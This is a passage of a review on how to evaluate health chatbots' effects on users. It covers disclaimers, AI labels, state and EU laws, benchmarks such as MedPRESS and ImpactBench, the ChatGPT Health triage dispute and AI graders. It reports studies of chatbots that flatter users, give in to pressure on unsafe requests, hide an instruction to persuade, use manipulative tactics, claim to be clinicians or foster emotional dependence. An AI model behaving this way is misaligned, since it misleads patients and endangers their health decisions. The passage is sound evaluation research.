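| After it, if people judge better | 75% | 14% | 44.5% | 1.75 |

A trust questionnaire might give the same result for both groups after the warning. But with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the discouraged group would reject about 14 more right answers and only 0.8 more wrong ones per 100 answers than before. The group with better judgement would reject about 5 more right answers and 1.3 more wrong ones. Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by repeating the experiment with more conversations and planted errors.

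### A warning on every answer

A fixed disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart, however it is worded. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If all of them carry a warning, 5% of the answers with a warning are wrong. Now suppose the warning appears on only 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Then 40 of the 135 answers with a warning are wrong (about 30%), compared with 10 of the 865 without one (about 1%). The selective warning is far more informative, but the ten wrong answers it missed would look safer than they did when every answer carried a warning.

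Uncertain wording can warn users about less reliable answers in particular, if it matches the model's actual uncertainty. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment it did match, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Earlier trials that Zhou and colleagues review also found that expressing uncertainty can reduce over-reliance, though the effects vary between tasks and users.

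Tentative wording did little in a survey of medical advice on 30 and 31 August 2025. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 AI-written exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache, heartburn and a child's fever. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded from 1 to 7. Averaged by type of answer, their ratings were as follows:

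| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

People seem to have thought good advice sounded confident, whether it was worded confidently or tentatively. However, some of the answers meant to sound tentative barely did. One told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers had not checked beforehand that the two styles sounded different.

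The survey's results on disclaimers are even harder to interpret. Across the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. The highest figure was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, then added a disclaimer. Since 77% of participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, they were probably reacting to the advice itself. For two inaccurate answers without a disclaimer, the share was about 88%. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

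The usual warning that AI can make mistakes repeats something most people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. When participants marked phrases as helpful or unhelpful, they preferred reminders to check results over statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles more reliably. A health chatbot's developer could provide this by publishing error rates for each kind of question.

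These preferences do not show which wording works. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which has an interest in how companies word their warnings. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about whether they check results, 75% said they did so at least sometimes. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and someone who relies on this would miss a plausible error about a medicine.

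A disclaimer might even increase trust. One of Todkar's 52 participants said that a warning made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence, though this is only an anecdote. The same survey indicates that people cannot reliably report how much a disclaimer influences them. Participants rated that influence at 3.40 out of 5 on average when a text ended with a disclaimer in bold type, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

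### Labels that identify the chatbot as AI

Two large experiments outside health tested labels in live conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for a political policy. The conversations took place in the last week of July 2026. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated.

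Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% recalled it, so they had not overlooked it. But at least 98% of every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one, so studies that measure noticing by recall also need a comparison group.

A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This disclosure gave people new information. The equivalent in health might be a notice that the chatbot's owner sells the supplement it recommends, though researchers would have to test whether that works as well.

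More specific warnings do not always reduce a chatbot's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong slightly lowered trust (d from −0.11 to −0.18), but did not reliably change how much people thought they had been in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

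A small benefit is still possible, because the intervals for how right people felt extend to about d = −0.2, beyond the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lower trust as proof that people will resist bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people often think a bias affects others more than themselves. Someone who wants a chatbot to confirm that a lump is harmless may also feel that the warning doesn't apply to them.

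### What the law requires

Several recent laws are based on the assumption that people are safer when they know what they are talking to. California's Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI developers and operators from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said it would ensure "a clear distinction" between a member of the care team and a chatbot. The governor approved it on 11 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). According to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, professional licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

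Other states have taken different approaches. Seven passed laws on consumer chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Nebraska requires disclosure, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Tennessee and Idaho ban false claims, and Utah permits mental health chatbots with disclosure, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* reports that five states restricted AI therapy that year, after Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025.

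| Law | Main rule for chatbots | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 489 | Must not imply that a licensed person provides the care | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Must disclose that it is AI and not claim to be designed for professional mental health care | Enacted 14 April 2026 |
| Tennessee and Idaho | Must not claim to be a qualified mental health professional | Enacted in spring 2026 |
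| Utah | May offer mental health support with disclosure | In force |
| Colorado | Must not provide therapy | In force since 12 August 2026 |
| Maine, LD 2082 | Must not provide therapy without a licensed professional | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users must know that they are interacting with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |

None of these laws appears to require a company to show that users understood. Colorado and Maine restrict the service itself, so their rules don't depend on what users believe. California's AB 489 removes a misleading cue but doesn't require companies to correct beliefs that users get from elsewhere. The EU rule requires companies to tell users they are dealing with AI unless that is already obvious, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the law does not prescribe a particular interface.

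Lawmakers could require evidence that users understand a chatbot's warnings, as the FDA sometimes does for drug labels. Testing only whether users know the chatbot is AI would be too easy, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could already tell. An AI label may matter more in a clinic's messaging system, where the reply could plausibly come from a nurse. For most health chatbots, it would be more useful to test what users believe about supervision, emergencies, errors and confidentiality. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed knew they were using a chatbot but were still wrong about the privacy of their chats.

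## Tests without human participants and what they miss

To find out what users believe, researchers have to recruit them, and the chatbot may have changed by the time the results appear. A model-only test needs no participants, so a developer can repeat it after every update. The tester sends the chatbot scripted messages, or has a second language model play the user, and then grades the replies.

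Research with people is much slower. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare, dated January 2023 to June 2026, from PubMed, an index of medical research. Only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The mean lag between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication grew from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. It would have reached 10.92 quarters (about 33 months) if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families, so they did move to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the lag from growing.

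The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the choice of model rather than to slow recruitment. In 62% of the randomised trials, the model came from a family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

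This argument is weaker than it looks. A trial that started with a current model may count as a study of a discontinued one only because it took so long. The comparison among current model families includes just 22 trials. The researchers also group records that name ChatGPT with those that name GPT-3.5, so a trial of a newer ChatGPT model may appear to have used an older one. Still, researchers can avoid starting a trial with an old model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced, though a change midway would make it harder to tell which model produced the result.

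Model-only tests can cover far more situations than tests with human participants. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored ten models on 809 behaviours that might help or harm users. They tested each behaviour in three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10).

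### What the tests score

Four kinds of behaviour matter most for the beliefs, trust and dependence of people who use health chatbots.

| Behaviour | What the tester counts | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and giving way under pressure | Conversations in which the model comes to agree with an unsafe belief | Whether the user would have acted on the belief anyway |
| Claiming to be human or a clinician | Replies that claim a body, a past or a professional role | Whether users believe the claim, or believe it without being told |
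| Asking key questions before advising | First replies that ask before they advise | Whether the user reads the questions and answers them correctly |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | Replies that invite the user to depend on the chatbot alone | Whether the user comes to need it |

Tests of whether a chatbot gives in to pressure usually follow a script in which the pressure grows. In *MedPRESS* (2026), each conversation starts with a health question and continues for five turns as the patient becomes more forceful. The tester records how often the model agrees to something unsafe and at which turn it gives in. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients press for care that guidelines advise against. According to *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), an earlier test called SycEval found that models gave in more often when a false claim was part of the first question than when the user raised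 it later as a challenge. A test that applies pressure only in later turns could therefore miss the more common failure.

Three preregistered experiments by Cheng and colleagues, described in *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026), provide direct evidence that flattery affects people. A single conversation with a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a personal conflict, but the experiments were not about symptoms. A chatbot's rate of unsafe agreement does not distinguish a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold but drops the idea after a firm refusal from one who would take some left over from last winter whatever the chatbot advised.

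*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models ask questions before giving advice. The researchers wrote four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a patient who is vomiting suggests food poisoning and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. On 28 July 2026 they ran the cases on OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first reply gave self-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, no first reply gave such advice.

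Even when instructed to ask questions first, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines, which could have revealed the danger. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, and the researchers present them as a demonstration. They also worry that a patient might read a few paragraphs about food poisoning and close the chat. The advice did come first in their test, but only a study with patients could measure how many would stop reading there.

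Tests of emotional reliance often use simulated users with mental health problems. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a scale from 1 to 10. A chatbot scores 1 if it keeps its distance and points users to support in their own lives, and 10 if it encourages exclusive attachment or takes on a therapist's role. This scale combines two different risks, since a user can mistake a chatbot for a qualified therapist without feeling attached to it.

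The scores also depend on how hard the simulated user pushes the model towards harmful behaviour. In ImpactBench, the simulated user tried to provoke this behaviour, and models avoided it in only 53.1% of the relevant tests. The figure therefore doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) also simulates the effect on users. After each exchange between a chatbot and a simulated student, a language model updated scores for the student's stress, self-reliance and dependence on AI. In all ten simulated classrooms, students with an affirming chatbot ended with higher dependence scores than those in the control condition. But a label shown to the language model influenced its judgements, and the paper states that the scores do not measure effects on human users.

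### Comparing the scores with people's reactions

A tester can check whether a score predicts anything about users by having people talk to models with high and low scores. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues did this for human-like behaviour in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). They first had a language model play the user in 960 conversations with each of four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the replies for behaviours such as claiming to have a body or expressing feelings. For 9 of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening reply, so a test with a single question would miss many of them.

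The researchers then asked 1,101 people to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many human-like behaviours and the other few. Participants rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, and the average was 4.0 out of 5 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. A randomly chosen user of the first version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

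Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and software estimated how far each description treated it as a person. By the same calculation, the more human-like version scored higher only about 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The behaviours therefore clearly affected ratings of human-likeness but hardly affected these descriptions.

This is still better support than most such tests have, but it covers only part of what a health tester needs. The experiment compared two very different versions, whereas the four ordinary models behaved much alike, so it does not show that a small difference in score between two products matters. The conversations were about friendship, life coaching, careers and planning, not health. A person can also call a chatbot human-like without believing that a human is replying.

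*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found a weaker link for manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

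In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of these tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on people's views or actions, so a developer who replaced the first with the second would have made the tactics less common without measurably reducing the chatbot's influence.

The health results were different. Participants compared two invented supplements, and the version instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The tactics may explain why, but Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their AI grader only on that subject. They also found more tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones. Like the results from the simulated patients in the Oxford trial,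 this suggests that a language model is a poor stand-in for a user.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A triage test led to the best-known argument about what a model-only result means. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether someone had given the patient false reassurance or alarm. They entered all 960 into ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January 2026, when it ran on GPT-5 mini with thinking. The prompt required one of four answers: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department now (D).

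For clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses, or 51.6%. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%, so the 51.6% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

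Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined the banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared too inconsistently for users to learn to rely on it. Only 4 of 14 vignettes triggered it. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 versions without test results, but in none of the 16 that added normal results.

According to Pulse, a publication for British GPs, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a version of this objection. They gave the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, these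 shares of the answers were not urgent enough:

| Wording of the case | Model must choose a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The rate tripled between the lowest and the highest cell, although the facts of the cases stayed the same. Free answers scored worse than multiple-choice answers here, so the results do not support the complaint that multiple choice made the models look unsafe. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the opposite. With their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. They first concluded that natural conversation improves triage performance, but now state that this does not hold in general.

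The scale is part of the explanation, because it has no option for being seen today. Many free answers advised the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high or they could not check it. The AI graders classed this advice as C. A physician among the researchers rated two sampled answers of this kind as safe, and disagreed that the asthma case clearly required D. If experts disagree about the right answer, some of the answers counted as errors are ones that some experts would accept.

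ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' region, so they tested the models through programming interfaces, which lack the product's own instructions and banners. Their results show that 51.6% is not a stable rate that applies to chatbots in general. They don't show that ChatGPT Health was safe or explain its erratic crisis banner. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that a product in public use gave dangerous answers to particular cases in January 2026, but not how often it fails in emergencies overall.

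More recent models have also made such mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' responses about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

Neither side of the dispute tested what a patient would do. By a keyword count, 60% of the free answers in the reply made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A person struggling to breathe would have to read that condition, judge whether it applied and act on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. This would test the model more fairly, but it would still assume that the patient answers every question.

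### Graders, clinicians and caregivers

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, because people cannot read tens of thousands of conversations. In ImpactBench, the AI grader agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases they checked. If guessing produces 50% agreement, 83.3% is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Graders do much worse at noticing what a medical answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini judge whether answers were complete. Their area under the curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the graders would have saved them almost no work.

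Even when an AI grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who fixed only what the grader flagged would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

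This comparison is less direct for the cases from OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 had applied the doctors' criteria, so one AI was partly being checked against another. But the graders did no better (0.49 to 0.56) on the other dataset, where clinicians had judged the answers themselves.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report better agreement. Their review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found that graders often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, though this varied substantially between tasks. The two findings are compatible, because it is easier to decide whether a reply claims to come from a nurse than to notice that it omits a drug interaction. Developers should therefore check a grader separately for each behaviour it scores.

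A grader that matched clinicians perfectly could still miss what matters to users. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (July 2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 American caregivers to rate 1,146 GPT-4o answers about children's infections. Before seeing the answers, caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most, but their overall satisfaction was most closely linked to how useful they found an answer (odds ratio 2.53, interval 1.95 to 3.27). Comprehensiveness had no clear link to satisfaction (1.05, interval 0.82 to 1.33), and many caregivers complained that answers were too long.

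Their reactions also depended on the situation. Disclaimers increased trust when the risk was high but reduced confidence when it was low. Some caregivers valued warm language, while others found it insincere coming from an AI. A rubric that awards the same points for a disclaimer or a kind phrase in every conversation would miss these differences.

A developer needs to know both whether users are satisfied with an answer and whether experts approve of it. A parent who is pleased with a short answer cannot know that it left out a danger sign. If the answer is long and includes the sign, a clinician may approve it but cannot tell whether the parent would have read that far.

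### Testing a product from outside

Independent researchers have further difficulties when they test consumer products. Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to find out whether health chatbots give different answers to different kinds of user, and met five barriers:

- Factual questions produced stable answers, which hid flattery that emerged over a longer conversation.
- Companies do not disclose whether location, cookies, past chats or other signals affect the answers, and researchers could not always reset a session.
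- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.
- Accuracy scores missed changes in tone, framing and omissions, and AI graders may share the biases of the models they grade.
- Products changed without version identifiers that would allow others to repeat a test.

This is an account of one team's attempt and does not measure how much each barrier distorts results, but other researchers have had the same problems. Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI's chat-latest, a name that OpenAI can point to a different model at any time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to study models instead of the product in dispute.

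Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to disclose which signals affect health answers, publish stable version identifiers and protect researchers who test in good faith. They also want health answers to be monitored after release, as regulators can require for medical devices. Version identifiers would be an easy first step and would reveal little about how a product works.

Without model identifiers, researchers may be unable to meet reporting guidelines. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of AI that supports decisions, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, both require researchers to identify the model they tested. Only half of the randomised trials that named a model family gave a version, an access date or similar detail in their indexed records.

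Testers assessing psychological risk need to identify the model, but that is not enough. The dispute over ChatGPT Health shows why they should also report results for several wordings and answer formats, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, and how often the graders disagreed. Testers should state whether they tested the product or only the underlying model, and whether anyone has compared the scores with real users' reactions.

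### Which questions need people

| Question | Can a model-only test answer it? | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version give way more often than the old one on the same script? | Yes | None needed |
| Does the crisis banner appear when it should? | Yes, for the cases tested in the product itself | Real conversations, to find cases the tester did not think of |
| Does the chatbot ever claim that a nurse is reading? | It can find examples but cannot rule them out | Real conversations, to find rare cases |
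| Do users think a nurse is reading? | No | Factual questions with an answer key |
| Do users follow wrong answers? | No | An experiment with planted errors |
| Does a warmer manner make users dependent? | No | A randomised trial lasting weeks or months |

A bad result from these tests can be enough to act on. If a chatbot tells someone with signs of ketoacidosis to sleep it off, the developer should fix it without waiting for a trial to show that users follow the advice. A good result is much less informative, because users can form false beliefs without prompting from the chatbot.

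An invented example shows how a developer could combine the two methods. Suppose it runs one user study with two versions of a chatbot. The first implies in 20% of conversations that a clinician is supervising, and 30% of its users believe this. The second implies it in 5% of conversations, and 25% of its users believe it. A straight line through these two points gives

share of users with the false belief = 23.3% + ⅓ × share of conversations with the claim

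A later version that never made the claim would get a perfect score on a model-only test. But the formula predicts that about 23% of its users would still think a clinician was supervising, perhaps because of an advert or a hospital's logo on the page. The developer could use the formula to judge small updates. For example, if an update raised the share of conversations containing the claim from 5% to 8%, about one more user in a hundred would hold the false belief. The developer would have to ask users again after a new advertising campaign or a redesign of the page.
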